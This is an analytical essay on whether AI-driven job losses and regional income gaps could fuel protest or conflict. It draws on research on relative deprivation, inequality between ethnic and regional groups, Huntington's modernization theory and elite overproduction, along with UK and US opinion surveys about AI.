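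The reaction to AI could therefore come late and seem sudden. If people mostly see others prospering, a country might stay calm for several years while the gap grows, and its government could mistake patience for consent. Stability would then depend on whether the gains reach more people before they lose patience. A fast transition could help if the gains spread quickly, but it could also make matters worse, because people whose occupation is disappearing would soon realize that they won't prosper too.

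The effect also works in reverse. Hirschman and Rothschild argue that when a neighbor loses his job, people worry that they will be next and rarely enjoy being relatively richer. The imaginary region may have no hopeful phase, because the first visible sign of AI there is a round of layoffs at the claims office, so the city and the region could respond to the same technology at different times.

### How well resentment predicts action

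Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation*, combined decades of research to find out how much the feeling matters. They found more than 860 studies and kept 210, with 293 independent samples and 186,073 respondents. They included a study only if its researchers had asked individuals directly how they or their group compared with some standard, and had then related the answers to another variable, such as health, prejudice or protest. They excluded studies whose researchers had inferred people's feelings from their income or education.

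The researchers measured the relationships as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average across all outcomes was small, at 0.14 for independent samples. The researchers suspected that poor measurement was hiding a stronger relationship, so they tested three improvements: measuring whether people felt the disadvantage was unfair or were upset by it, rather than only whether they noticed it; matching group deprivation with group outcomes and individual deprivation with individual ones; and using more reliable measures.

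Pettigrew gives the results for collective behavior, which ranged from signing petitions and joining strikes to approving of political violence and taking part in riots. The correlation averaged 0.153 over all tests, but only 0.065 in the nine that had none of the three improvements. It was 0.211 in the 23 tests that measured felt injustice on behalf of a group but used less reliable questions, and 0.234 in the 18 tests that had all three improvements.

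It makes sense that group feelings predict protest better than individual ones. A person who resents her own position can try to change jobs, but no one can fix a town's decline alone, and a successful protest helps everyone there. Resentment also differs from envy. Smith and colleagues describe envy as private and directed at people who have more, whereas people often share resentment openly and direct it at the system that produced the difference.

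The advantage of asking about feelings is less clear for collective behavior than for other outcomes. When Smith and colleagues looked at feelings without also matching the levels, measures of felt injustice predicted collective behavior no better than measures of a noticed difference (correlations of 0.14 and 0.15). Asking people about their group probably accounts for more of the improvement than asking whether they are angry. Only nine projects asked directly about anger or resentment, and their average correlation across all outcomes was 0.34.

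Even a correlation of 0.234 means that resentment accounts for only about 5.5 percent of the variation in collective behavior between people. That is typical of a useful predictor in social psychology, but too weak to forecast a riot. Most of the studies also measured people only once, so joining a protest may have led some of them to see their situation as unjust.

The effect also differs between countries. *Cultural Values Moderate the Impact of Relative Deprivation* (Smith, Ryan and colleagues, 2018) extended the analysis to 31 countries and 200,578 participants. Relative deprivation predicted people's reactions more strongly in individualistic countries, which emphasize personal achievement and autonomy. The difference was clear only in nationally representative samples. More than a third of all the samples were American, while China and several other countries had one each.

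They then surveyed 6,112 students in 28 countries. Individual deprivation again had stronger effects in more individualistic countries. For group deprivation, the students compared their country with other countries, so we can learn little from the survey about regions that resent their own capital. Still, it would be risky to assume that a gap that angers Americans will anger Indonesians as much.

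### Why so much discontent leads to so little revolt

Revolt is rare even though discontent is common. If most people in a country feel unfairly treated in most years, that feeling can't explain why they rebelled in a particular year. Prominent scholars of civil war, including the economist Paul Collier and the political scientist James Fearon, have argued that greed drives rebellion more than grievance does, according to the encyclopedia entry *Relative Deprivation*.

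Critics also attacked the early evidence. Gurr had inferred deprivation from trends in trade, the cost of living and economic growth, and from news reports of crop failures and unemployment. None of these measures how individuals felt. Drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for a whole population is called the *ecological fallacy*. For example, a country could have high unemployment and many riots even if all the rioters had jobs.

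Pettigrew replies that the critics relied on the same kind of figures. One of the studies they cited compared unemployment rates in Northern Ireland with deaths from political violence between 1922 and 1985 and found no relationship. That result counts against the theory that unemployment causes violence, but it doesn't show whether the people who fought felt deprived. Pettigrew concedes that researchers in the 1960s went too far in claiming that relative deprivation alone could explain protest movements, and he now claims only a modest role for it.

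The reply is fair, but it also removes the most dramatic evidence for the theory, Gurr's national comparisons. The remaining evidence is mostly surveys that link resentment to fairly mild forms of action. These surveys support the idea that resentment makes people more willing to protest. They provide much less evidence that it leads to violence, which also depends on group identity and a belief that action will work. In *Why Men Rebel Redux*, written 40 years after his book, Gurr still starts from individuals, but he prefers to speak of grievances and a sense of injustice. He thinks any analysis should first establish what people's grievances are.

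The same caution applies to maps of AI exposure. People in a county where AI could do many of their tasks may not resent it, and finding out whether they do requires asking them. In 26 studies that allowed a comparison, people's own sense of relative deprivation had an average correlation of 0.18 with the outcomes, against 0.12 for their actual income.

### What people think of AI's gains

King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) describes a survey of 2,000 people in the United Kingdom in April 2026, with separate samples of young people, students and employers. Only 7 percent of the public thought society would share AI's economic benefits fairly, while 65 percent expected them to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. Employers have more reason to defend the current arrangement, but 58 percent of them expected the same.

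King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), a summary of the same survey, reports that 58 percent of workers said they should benefit from AI's productivity gains through higher pay. Yet 59 percent of the public expected companies to spend the savings on more AI, and only 15 percent expected them to hire people in new roles. This is close to the gap Gurr described between what people think they are entitled to and what they think they will get.

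Americans seem to hold similar views. In January 2026, an Ipsos poll found that 55 percent of them expected AI to increase income inequality and polarize society, compared with 51 percent in the British survey. Americans were also more likely to agree strongly (27 percent compared with 18 percent).

These answers show that many people expect an unfair outcome, but not that they are angry about it. The survey had no question about whether people felt resentful on behalf of a particular group, so it would not have met the standards Smith and colleagues set for measuring relative deprivation. Opinions may also be shallow, since 22 percent of the public didn't know who would get the benefits.

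King's College London also asked whether job losses would lead to unrest:

| View of AI's effect on jobs | Public | University students | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will eliminate jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest | 22% | 34% | 10% |
| Will eliminate jobs, but not fast enough to cause civil unrest | 31% | 33% | 44% |
| Will create new jobs fast enough to avoid major disruption | 16% | 24% | 35% |
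| Don't know | 31% | 10% | 10% |

A fifth of the public expects unrest, but that figure doesn't measure how many people plan to join in. A shopkeeper who fears for his windows would give the same answer as a student who is ready to march. The question is also limited to unrest caused by rapid job losses, so it doesn't count people who expect unrest over electricity bills or inequality instead.

In the survey, 69 percent of workers were worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI, but only 38 percent were worried that AI would replace their own job. Since group deprivation predicts protest better than personal deprivation does, worry about the wider economy could matter more politically than worry about one's own job. That depends on whether people see those who lose their jobs as part of their own group, because a secure worker may feel sorry for strangers in another town but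 do nothing.

The British public shows little sign of the hopeful phase of the tunnel effect. Only 28 percent were excited about new job opportunities from AI, and 55 percent were not. University students are more hopeful, with 56 percent excited, yet they are also the group most likely to expect unrest. If companies keep cutting entry-level jobs, students will be more disappointed than people who never expected much from AI.

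The angriest people may therefore not be the poorest. Pettigrew notes that the better-off members of disadvantaged groups often protest more than the worst-off, partly because they have more contact with people who are richer still. In the British survey, 45 percent of graduates were worried about losing their own jobs to AI, compared with 34 percent of other workers. A young programmer who shares an apartment with an employee of an AI company faces a painful comparison every evening, while the clerk in the imaginary region may know nobody who has become rich from AI.

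The sociologist Robin Williams suggested in 1975 that relative deprivation does most to sustain protest when it comes suddenly to a large, cohesive group that has recently gained economic and political power, and when the authorities seem weak or divided. Urban professionals who lost their status within a few years would fit that description better than clerical workers spread across many small cities. But professionals have more savings and better prospects, so many of them might look for a new career before protesting.

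The clerks' most vivid comparison may be with their own past. In the studies that Pettigrew reviews, resentment from comparisons with one's own past was a particularly strong predictor of individual behavior, which includes drinking, drug use and absence from work, with an average correlation of 0.31. A region badly hurt by AI could therefore see drinking and drug problems rise long before it saw protests.

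Whether people resent falling behind depends largely on how they explain other people's gains. Research in New Zealand found that group deprivation had less effect on political mobilization among people who believed that the social system was fair. A laid-off clerk may be sad about losing her job without resenting a city lawyer who she thinks earned a raise by learning to use AI well. She is more likely to resent her employer if she believes it cut her job to pay for computers and kept the savings, because she can easily imagine a fairer alternative and has someone to blame.

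## When the gap follows group lines

People who lose out can more easily blame the winners when the two groups already see themselves as different peoples. If the imaginary region has its own language, a clerk there may conclude that the city took her job for its own people, even though clerks in the city are losing theirs too. In *Horizontal Inequalities as a Cause of Conflict* (2010), the development economist Frances Stewart argues that inequality between groups with a shared identity raises the risk of violence in a way that inequality between individuals does not. Most multiethnic countries are peaceful, so she doesn't think cultural difference is enough to cause violence, and she sees the danger when it coincides with economic and political inequality.

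In Stewart's account, poverty and poor schooling tend to motivate ordinary members of a group, while exclusion from power motivates its leaders. Her main example is Côte d'Ivoire, where the north had long been much poorer than the south. President Félix Houphouët-Boigny kept the peace for decades with a government that included people from both regions. After he died in 1993, his successors barred a northern politician from running for president and denied many northerners citizenship and the vote. Civil war eventually followed. The economic gap had existed all along, but the distribution of power had changed.

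Conflict seems less likely when one group has political power and another is richer, as in Malaysia. By this reasoning, a region that AI has made poorer is less likely to see conflict if its politicians sit in the cabinet, where they can ask for help.

### What the Gini coefficient misses

Economists and political scientists who looked for a link between inequality and civil war mostly used the Gini coefficient, and the best-known studies found no link. Some took this as evidence that grievances don't explain war, although the Gini coefficient doesn't show which groups the rich and the poor belong to.

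*Square Pegs in Round Holes*, by Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch, compared the two kinds of inequality across countries from 1960 to 2005. The Gini coefficient had no clear effect on the overall risk of civil war, but a wider gap between the national average income and that of the poorest ethnic group raised the risk. If that group had a third of the average income instead of half, the odds of a new civil war were about 38 percent higher. The two measures can differ within one country, as in Russia, where incomes looked fairly equal in 2000 even though the Chechens were several times poorer than the average Russian.

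They then used data up to 1999 to forecast which of 130 countries would have a new civil war in the next decade. Of the 26 that did, a model with the Gini coefficient and ethnic diversity identified four. A model with inequality between groups identified eight and raised 9 false alarms, compared with 10 for the first model, but it still missed 18 wars.

The Gini coefficient did have a modest link to wars in which rebels didn't organize along ethnic lines, where one would expect class to matter. The link disappeared when Buhaug and colleagues switched to a dataset of larger wars.

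Østby (2008), in *Polarization, Horizontal Inequalities and Violent Civil Conflict*, similarly found in household surveys from 36 developing countries that social inequality between groups predicted the outbreak of conflict, while inequality between individuals did not. Stewart also cites an analysis by Østby of 55 countries, in which the probability of conflict tripled when the gap in household assets between ethnic groups rose from the average to the level of the most unequal 5 percent of cases.

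### Measuring 733 groups from maps

The most ambitious test is Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch's *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (2011), which starts from a list of 733 ethnic groups in 155 states. A group is on the list if at least one organization promotes its interests in national politics or the state discriminates against it politically.

Few governments publish incomes by ethnic group, so the researchers estimated them from maps. One map shows estimated economic output in 1990 for every cell of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude across the world. Another shows where each group lives. They laid the second map over the first, added up the output inside each group's territory and divided it by the group's population. In Yugoslavia, for example, the Slovenes came out among the richest groups and the Albanians of Kosovo among the poorest.

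They counted a group as rebelling if an organization fighting the state claimed to act at least partly in the group's name and a significant number of the group's members took part. The main analysis covers 1991 to 2005. It leaves out groups that dominated the government, since they would be rebelling against themselves, and groups of under 500,000 people, whose income can't be estimated reliably from the maps. That left 3,967 observations, each covering one group in one year, with only 42 outbreaks of war.

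Their measure of inequality is the squared logarithm of the group's average income (g) divided by the national average (G):

score = [ln(g/G)]²

A region with half the average income scores about 0.48, which is the square of −0.69, the natural logarithm of 0.5. A region with 1.1 times the average scores only about 0.01. Because the logarithm is squared, a region with double the average income scores the same as one with half.

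The score had a coefficient of 1.73 in the model that also accounted for political exclusion. A region with half the average income has a score of 0.48, which multiplies the odds by e^(1.73 × 0.48), or about 2.3.

| Group's income compared with the national average | Score | Yearly odds of a new rebellion compared with a group at the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.01 | 1.02 times |
| 0.8 times | 0.05 | 1.09 times |
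| Half or double | 0.48 | 2.3 times |
| A third or triple | 1.21 | 8.1 times |

If a group with average income had a 1 percent chance of starting a rebellion in a given year, a group with half that income would have a chance of about 2.3 percent. Because the data include so few wars, the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 3 percent. In separate tests, poorer and richer groups were both more likely to fight than groups near the average, and by similar amounts.

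Exclusion from the central government multiplied the odds by 3.2. Exclusion and income did not interact in the model, but because the model multiplies odds, poverty still adds more risk where the risk is already high. In the same example, an excluded group with average income would have a yearly risk of about 3.1 percent, and one with half the average income about 7 percent. These results support Stewart's claim that the combination is worst, although researchers disagree about whether each kind of exclusion strengthens the other's effect.

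### How large an AI shock would have to be

Suppose the imaginary region's income starts at the national average. If AI lowers its relative income by a fifth, a terrible local recession, its odds of rebellion rise by only 9 percent. For the odds to double, its income would have to fall to about 53 percent of the national average.

That could happen without anyone in the region earning less. If incomes there stagnated while the rest of the country grew by 3 percent a year, the region would take about 21 years to fall that far behind. If AI raised growth elsewhere to 10 percent a year, it would take less than seven years.

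The same shock matters more in a country that is already divided. If a region with 60 percent of the average income loses a fifth of its income, it drops to 48 percent of the average, and its odds rise by about 62 percent. On this evidence, AI is more dangerous when it widens an existing gap than when it creates a new one.

The known differences in AI adoption are much smaller by comparison. About 28 percent of businesses in the District of Columbia use AI, twice the share in West Virginia. If all businesses were the same size, even a 20 percent rise in output at every business that uses AI would make West Virginia fall behind the District by less than 3 percent. Mass layoffs, or profits that flow to one region for years, could open a much larger gap.

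These calculations stretch the evidence, because the researchers compared groups whose relative incomes had differed for a long time. They justify using a single year of income data by arguing that such gaps hardly change. The Albanians of Kosovo, for example, were at the bottom of Yugoslavia's income ranking in both the 1950s and the 1970s. A fast transition would change these gaps, and the data contain few examples of that.

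The closest evidence comes from Indonesia. A study that Stewart describes found more deadly communal violence in districts where child mortality differed more between groups, and in districts where that difference had grown. A sudden gap might therefore be more dangerous than the table suggests, but people might need years to see it as a group injustice.

### How far to trust the estimates

The income map depends on official statistics, which are often unreliable in countries that have civil wars. In Myanmar, it shows nearly every group close to the national average, while satellite images of night lights show large gaps. In *Triangulating horizontal inequality*, Cederman, Weidmann and Bormann therefore combined three sources, relying mostly on official figures where those are reliable, on night lights where the figures are unreliable, and on surveys where groups live side by side.

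With this measure and a longer period, 1946 to 2009, the odds of rebellion were about 1.5 times as high for a group with half the average income as for a group with average income. The multiple in the 2011 study was also smaller, about 1.4, when the data went back to 1946. The estimate of 2.3 may therefore be too high outside the turbulent years after the Cold War. In the combined data, poverty raised the risk mostly among groups excluded from power.

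The result for richer groups is shakier. Some groups that look richest, such as the Ijaw in Nigeria and the Bakongo in Angola, are actually poor but live beside oil fields. In one version of the later analysis, the effect for rich groups collapsed once the Bakongo were removed. But the 2011 study found a larger effect for rich groups after subtracting oil income. *Horizontal inequality and armed conflict*, a 2018 literature review by Hillesund, Bahgat and colleagues, found solid support for the link between inequality and violence among relatively deprived groups.

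War also makes people poor, so the causation could run backward. Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch dropped every group that was already fighting in 1990, and the coefficient barely changed (1.72 instead of 1.73). Wars already under way in 1990 therefore don't explain the result, but a war that ended in the 1980s could still have left a group both poor and ready to fight again.

Another objection is that the inequality that matters is within groups. In *A Model of Ethnic Conflict* (2017), the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray argue that conflict needs both money and fighters. Rich members of a group can spare the money, and poor members give up little pay by fighting. A group with both can fight more cheaply than one where everyone has a middling income. For instance, Irish people in the United States helped fund the Irish Republican Army.

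Huber and Mayoral (2019) tested this idea with surveys. *Social divisions and Conflict*, by Esteban and Mayoral, reports that the 2019 study found inequality within groups was strongly associated with how severe civil wars were, and less strongly with whether wars began. The study found no robust evidence that inequality between groups starts wars. Cederman, Weidmann and Bormann reply that researchers have to patch such data together from different surveys, which are scarcest in countries at war.

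Both theories can be right, since one mainly concerns how wars start and the other how they continue. AI could create both conditions if a few members of a group grew rich from it while many of the group's young people couldn't find work. Where poor groups do fight more, they may do so because they have little to lose rather than because they resent the gap. In that case, jobs or payments would reduce the risk even if people still felt wronged.

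### Regions that want to leave

Economic gaps between groups mostly predict wars over territory, in which a region wants autonomy or independence. Wars over control of the central government are more closely linked to political discrimination. In the analysis by Buhaug and colleagues, the yearly risk of an ethnic war over the government was under 0.3 percent in countries with very little discrimination and 1.3 percent in countries where a large group suffered it.

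People in a poor region may want to secede because they think the rest of the country has denied them development and public services, while people in a rich region may want to secede because they resent paying more in taxes than they get back. Slovenia and Croatia were the richest parts of Yugoslavia when they broke away. Biafra, whose secession began the Nigerian civil war of the late 1960s, was also relatively rich. But rich regions have more to lose from secession, and some of their people usually live elsewhere in the country.

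Much of the research on group inequality covers only developing countries, but one study of separatism includes rich ones. Stewart reports that Graham Brown's study of 31 countries in Europe, the Americas and Asia found that separatist conflict was more likely the further a region's income was above or below the national average.

This complicates compensation. Suppose the prosperous city belongs to a region with its own language, and the government taxes AI profits there to help the clerks elsewhere. The payments may calm the poor region but give the rich one a reason to secede. Stewart warns that programs for particular groups, such as job quotas, can antagonize everyone else and make group identity more important. Progressive taxes and regional spending are less likely to have these effects, though they may do less to close the gap. Wage insurance for anyone who loses a job is also less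 likely to antagonize other groups.

*Inequality and Identity-Based Conflict* (2020) warns that closing a gap between groups can also make conflict worse. Esteban and Mayoral describe a model in which a poor group's rising income makes its members less inclined to attack, but provokes violence from a richer group that fears losing its advantages. Generative AI could instead narrow some gaps by threatening well-paid office work in rich regions. Measured inequality would then fall while people in those regions grew angrier.

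### What could serve as a group boundary

All of this research concerns ethnic groups or regions in armed conflict, often in poor states. In the 2011 study, a group in a country ten times richer than another had about a seventh of the odds of rebellion, other things being equal. A region with half the average income in the richer country would still have much lower odds than an average group in the poorer one. The estimates therefore give little reason to expect AI to cause civil war in a rich democracy.

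They also don't measure riots or mass protest, which are more likely there. Stewart cites the closest evidence, which comes from surveys in 17 African countries. People who thought the government treated their ethnic group unfairly were more willing to accept political violence and took part in more demonstrations. This fits the finding that group relative deprivation predicts protest better than personal deprivation does.

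For any of this to apply to AI, the people who lose out would need to form a group somewhat like an ethnic one. Its members would need to recognize each other, find it hard to leave the group, and have leaders or organizations.

Regional gaps come closest to ethnic and religious ones in their link to conflict. Østby's work on 55 countries found a significant link between group inequality and conflict whether she defined groups by ethnicity, religion or region. *Regional Inequalities and Civil Conflict in Sub-Saharan Africa*, which covers 22 countries, found that conflicts were more likely to begin in regions that had fewer household assets than the rest of the country, and in regions that were very unequal internally. But regions often have ethnic identities too, so these results don't show that the same is true of ordinary administrative regions. People can also move out of a region, at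 least if they can afford housing in the city.

In *Identities in Conflict*, Genicot and Ray (2024) argue that poor people struggle to fight a class conflict because they lack money and their opponents have plenty. Even if they win, they need control of taxes or land law to collect the gains. It can be easier to exclude others in a similar economic position from jobs, housing or government quotas, using ethnicity or religion to decide whom to exclude. A laid-off clerk may therefore turn against immigrants who compete for the remaining jobs rather than against the owners of AI companies.

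In one model, people who lose hope of economic success put their effort into gaining status or resources for their identity group. This effort achieves the most when the rival group is fairly large. If one side has 100 units of resources, an additional unit achieves about five times as much against a rival with 50 as against a rival with 5. So AI could inflame an ethnic conflict even if it hurt both groups equally. This prediction is theoretical, and nobody has tested it on job losses from AI.

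A society can also split along several lines at once. Esteban and Ray, in a working paper also titled *A Model of Ethnic Conflict*, show that this makes it less stable when people are fighting over resources that can be divided up, such as money. A government that settles a dispute between regions may upset the balance between classes. When people are fighting over public goods, which everyone in a group shares, having several divisions makes society more stable.

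Education and party are harder cases. Graduates and nongraduates often belong to the same families, and few people join an organization because they lack a degree. If AI takes graduates' jobs, education may not even separate winners from losers. Parties do have leaders, money and members, but people can switch parties, and a party that loses one election can win the next. In the United States, the counties most exposed to AI lean Democratic, but they won't necessarily lose out. Party would become a more dangerous dividing line if one party represented the losing regions and had no realistic chance of returning to power.

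### Where AI could deepen old divisions

In several countries the old divisions are well documented, but what AI would do to them is conjecture.

- **Côte d'Ivoire:** The gap between north and south has already contributed to a civil war. AI investment might concentrate in Abidjan, the commercial capital, which is in the south. The danger would depend heavily on whether northerners had a fair share of power at the time.
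- **South Africa:** Census data show even larger income gaps between racial groups than maps and surveys do. AI profits could widen them if they go mainly to people who already own shares. But the Black majority can win elections, so economic and political exclusion no longer coincide as they did under apartheid.
- **India:** The Naga, one of the country's poorer groups, have rebelled in the northeast. AI could leave such regions further behind, but it could also hurt richer cities such as Bengaluru by replacing outsourced programming and office work.
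- **Spain:** The Basques are richer than the national average and have a history of violent separatism. If AI firms cluster in the Basque Country, its residents may object more strongly to sharing their tax revenue. Since the evidence on rich groups is weak, a dispute over taxes seems much likelier than renewed violence.

The United States has better regional data on AI use, but its states are a poor match for the groups in these studies. West Virginia lags in AI adoption, but its people share a language with most of the country, can move to another state, and elect as many senators as Californians do.

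## Why rapid change strains political institutions

Studies of group inequality mostly compare gaps that had existed for decades. Other researchers have studied how rapid economic change affects a country's politics. In *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force*, Olson (1963) argued against the assumption that economic growth makes countries stable, which he had found in a World Bank president's speech and a report by Richard Nixon.

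Mancur Olson, an American economist, thought that rapid growth loosens people's ties to class, family and place. According to The American Interest's *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (2006), he expected trouble both from the new rich, who have money but lack the prestige and political power of the old elite, and from the new poor, who have lost a settled position. Many people also move to cities, where new ideas spread faster and agitation is easier.

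Olson argued that fast growth could make most people poorer for a while. Investment leaves less to consume, prices often rise faster than wages, and a few people may get most of the gains. Suppose five people earn 40, 40, 60, 60 and 100, and growth changes their incomes to 35, 35, 50, 70 and 160. The average rises from 60 to 70, but three of the five are worse off, and the median, the income of the person in the middle, falls from 60 to 50.

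Some of Olson's examples were poor. He cited the rise in Czechoslovakia's Communist vote during the boom of the 1950s, although the government controlled those elections. Japan and West Germany grew very fast after 1945 and remained stable, which The American Interest attributes to clear rules that the Allies largely imposed. Olson himself called it absurd to explain instability by growth alone. In a footnote, he added that his thesis fits the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand least, because their institutions had developed amid rapid change from the start. His thesis is therefore a doubtful guide to how Americans will react to AI.

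### Huntington's three ratios

The political scientist Samuel Huntington developed these ideas into a more general theory in *Political Order and Political Decay*, the opening chapter of *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968). He argued that modern countries are stable but that becoming modern is dangerous. Among countries where 25 to 60 percent of people could read, 96 percent were unstable, compared with half of the least literate countries and 22 percent of the most literate.

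Samuel Huntington thought that faster modernization made countries less stable. Across 67 countries, the rate of change in indicators such as literacy, urbanization and radio ownership had a correlation of 0.65 with political instability. According to one estimate he cited, England took 183 years to consolidate a modernizing leadership and the United States took 89. Countries that began in the early twentieth century took 29 years on average, so they had to build a central government, an economy and a welfare system all at once.

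Huntington expressed the process as three ratios:

- social mobilization ÷ economic development = social frustration
- social frustration ÷ mobility opportunities = political participation
- political participation ÷ political institutionalization = political instability

*Social mobilization* here means the changes, such as schooling, city life and mass media, that show people new ways to live and make them want more. It doesn't mean acting together for a political aim. If the economy can't satisfy people's new wants, they become frustrated. They may stay out of politics if they can get ahead by moving to a city or finding a better job. If they can't, they make demands on the government.

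Those demands cause instability only if political institutions can't handle them. Huntington judged institutions by whether they can adapt to new tasks, have many parts, are independent of any single social group, and are internally united. Strong parties, for example, let people who are new to politics work their way up through existing organizations, a route they lack in a country run by one man.

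In one analysis Huntington cited, 36 countries had high frustration by this kind of measure, and only two of them were very stable. Of the 26 with low frustration, six were very unstable. But the evidence on economic growth alone went against Olson. Faster growth was associated with less domestic violence across 53 countries (a correlation of −0.43), and among 34 of the poorer ones there was almost no relationship (−0.07). Huntington concluded that rising aspirations are much more destabilizing than rising output.

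### Putting AI into the ratios

Huntington gave his terms no units, so numbers can only illustrate the logic. Suppose every term starts at 1 and AI then raises output by half but closes half of the routes into good careers, while people's aspirations and the country's institutions stay the same. Frustration falls to 0.67 (1 ÷ 1.5), but participation rises to 1.33 (0.67 ÷ 0.5). Because institutions haven't changed, instability also rises to 1.33, even though the country is 50 percent richer.

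This combination hardly arises in Huntington's account, in which growth usually creates openings for ambitious people. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes how AI could bring growth without those openings. Managers see plausible output from an AI system, conclude that it has replaced human skill, and stop hiring juniors. Output holds up for years because experienced staff are still there to check it. Meanwhile, fewer young people get the supervised practice they need to become experienced. Rohde offers a theory without new data and draws mainly on software development.

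The other terms fit AI less well. People in rich countries already live in cities, can read, and follow the news, so AI can't mobilize them the way schools and radios mobilized peasants. Their frustration would come from losing what they expected to keep. Huntington allowed for this, noting that revolutions often follow a sharp downturn, as in Davies's J-curve.

Output is also a poor measure of whether people's wants are satisfied. If AI profits go mainly to shareholders, the economy can grow by half while the claims clerk in the imaginary region gets none of the gain. For her, the denominator of the first ratio is her pay and the services she receives, which may shrink.

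The last ratio is the most reassuring for rich democracies. They have old parties, courts and local governments, and nearly every adult can vote, so displaced workers already have a way to take part in politics. Huntington's figures suggest that rich countries can grow fast and stay calm. But these countries have no experience of office careers closing within a few years, and institutions that took a century to absorb new voters may not retrain clerks quickly.

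### Does modernization cause revolution at all?

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Does Modernization Breed Revolution?* (Tilly, 1973) that Huntington's theory was partly circular, because a researcher who sees a revolution can always conclude that the institutions were too weak for the demands on them. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure that weakness beforehand. Plenty of monarchies and military dictatorships looked as rigid as those that had revolutions, but had none themselves.

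He also objected that most of the evidence compared different countries over a few years. Testing a claim about the pace of change requires comparing faster and slower periods in the same country. Tilly and his collaborators had done this for France from 1830 onward and found that periods of rapid urbanization tended to have less collective violence than others. Newcomers to cities weren't especially prone to protest either. In Gurr's study of 114 countries, the pace of industrialization and urbanization was no longer an explanation once he considered factors such as discrimination and the legitimacy of the regime.

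In Tilly's alternative, groups compete for influence over a government. Some are insiders, whose claims the government routinely meets, and others are challengers. Violence tends to cluster when groups gain or lose insider status, because both kinds of group believe that others are denying them their rights. Economic change matters indirectly, by altering which groups exist and what resources they have.

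His opening example is the Sicilian revolution of January 1848, which broke out on a poor agricultural island before the industrial centers of France and Germany rose up. Free coastal trade with the mainland had hurt Sicily's local industries, and one historian he quotes thought the island's small middle class sought power to survive, not because it was growing stronger. The revolutionaries, who ranged from liberal aristocrats to landless farmworkers, soon fell out, and the king had regained control by May 1849.

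In this view, the people most worth watching during a fast transition are insiders who are losing status. Lawyers, accountants and civil servants have professional associations and contacts in government, and they are used to being heard. If AI took away their status within five years, they could resist more effectively than clerks who never had influence, and they could lend their skills to an angrier group. Tilly thought such alliances between insiders and challengers strongly aided revolution. But he also thought a revolution required a rival group that claimed the right to govern, and professionals who lose income don't usually make that claim.

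### Booms and slumps

In *Does Economic Growth Lead to Political Stability?*, Paldam (1998) summed up the dispute as two hypotheses. Growth may please people and make governments popular, or it may cause so much upheaval that politics becomes unstable, particularly where the political system is not well established. Later tests have mostly found slumps more dangerous than booms. In the study of 150 countries that cast doubt on the J-curve, low short-term growth raised the probability of revolution.

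Price shocks are useful for testing whether rapid change strains political institutions, because a single country usually can't control world prices. Ishak and Farzanegan (2021) studied 144 countries from 1991 to 2015 and found that negative oil price shocks led to more protests, while a large shadow economy (work hidden from the authorities) reduced them. *Social Unrest and Fuel Prices*, which covers 101 developing countries from 2001 to 2020, found that rising fuel prices led to more unrest, mainly demonstrations against the government. The effect was stronger in downturns and where governments spent little on health and education. A government that cut public services to pay for AI infrastructure might therefore face more unrest when power bills rose.

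Economic discontent seems to matter less for unrest in rich countries than in developing ones. In October 2025, World Bank researchers presented a comparison of survey answers with counts of protests and general strikes in Europe and the developing world. On average, people's views of political conditions predicted unrest and their views of the economy did not, although economic discontent did seem to matter in developing countries. Each additional percentage point of people dissatisfied with how democracy works was associated with 1.9 percent more nonviolent events. At that rate, if AI raised the dissatisfied share from 40 to 50 percent, there would be about a fifth more of these events, which is a noticeable increase but far from a breakdown of government.

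These results suggest that an AI boom wouldn't destabilize a rich country merely by being fast. Job losses would be more dangerous if they came in a recession or if voters concluded that democracy had stopped working for them. The results are national, so they may miss the effects of a local slump.

### Too many graduates, too few positions

The sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed a narrower explanation in his 1991 book *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World*. He argued that population growth in states such as seventeenth-century England and eighteenth-century France pushed up prices, which lowered real wages and strained royal finances. Population growth also increased the number of qualified men competing for a limited number of elite positions. A state broke down when financial crisis, conflict among elites and popular anger came together.

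Peter Turchin extended the idea to modern countries and popularized the term *elite overproduction*. When more people expect high positions than a society can provide, some of the disappointed turn against the system and offer to lead other discontented people. Turchin's index of political stress multiplies popular hardship, competition among elites and the state's financial weakness. If each rises by 20 percent, the index rises by about 73 percent (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73).

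In 2010, Peter Turchin forecast that the United States and western Europe would become more unstable over the next decade. Protests and riots did increase, which he counts as a success. Critics reply that so broad a forecast was easy to fulfill. He didn't specify what the unrest would be about, and the American protests of 2020 followed a police killing during a pandemic, neither of which had much to do with an oversupply of lawyers. Historians also object that long cycles give researchers few cases to test, and that "elite" can mean a landed noble in one century and anyone with a degree in another.

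Huntington noticed a similar problem in South Korea in the 1960s. Seoul's law schools produced about 18 times as many graduates in 1960 as the profession could absorb, and students were the main source of the country's instability in the following years. Huntington thought discontented people became more destabilizing the more education they had. By his account, university graduates prepare revolutions, secondary-school leavers plan coups, and people with only primary schooling commit arson and assault.

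The Arab Spring of 2011 revived interest in these ideas. As protests spread, Stanford CDDRL's *Political order in Egypt* called Huntington's book singularly relevant to events in Tunisia and Egypt. The economists Filipe Campante and Davin Chor argued in 2012 that Arab countries, especially those with the largest uprisings, had expanded schooling rapidly while jobs for educated people remained scarce. Using international surveys, they later found that educated people who earned less than their schooling would predict were more likely to protest.

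One proposed explanation is that graduates give up less by taking part in politics when their job prospects are poor. A graduate can use her skills in speaking, writing and organizing either at work or in politics, so she sacrifices less by using them in politics if nobody pays her well for them at work. She doesn't have to be angrier than anyone else for this to be true. However, this doesn't explain why the uprisings came when they did, since schooling and job markets change slowly and the protests spread within weeks.

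AI could produce the same surplus by removing jobs. Suppose 100 graduates compete for 80 professional jobs, so 20 miss out. If AI removes a quarter of those jobs, 60 remain and 40 graduates miss out, twice as many as before, even though the number of graduates hasn't changed.

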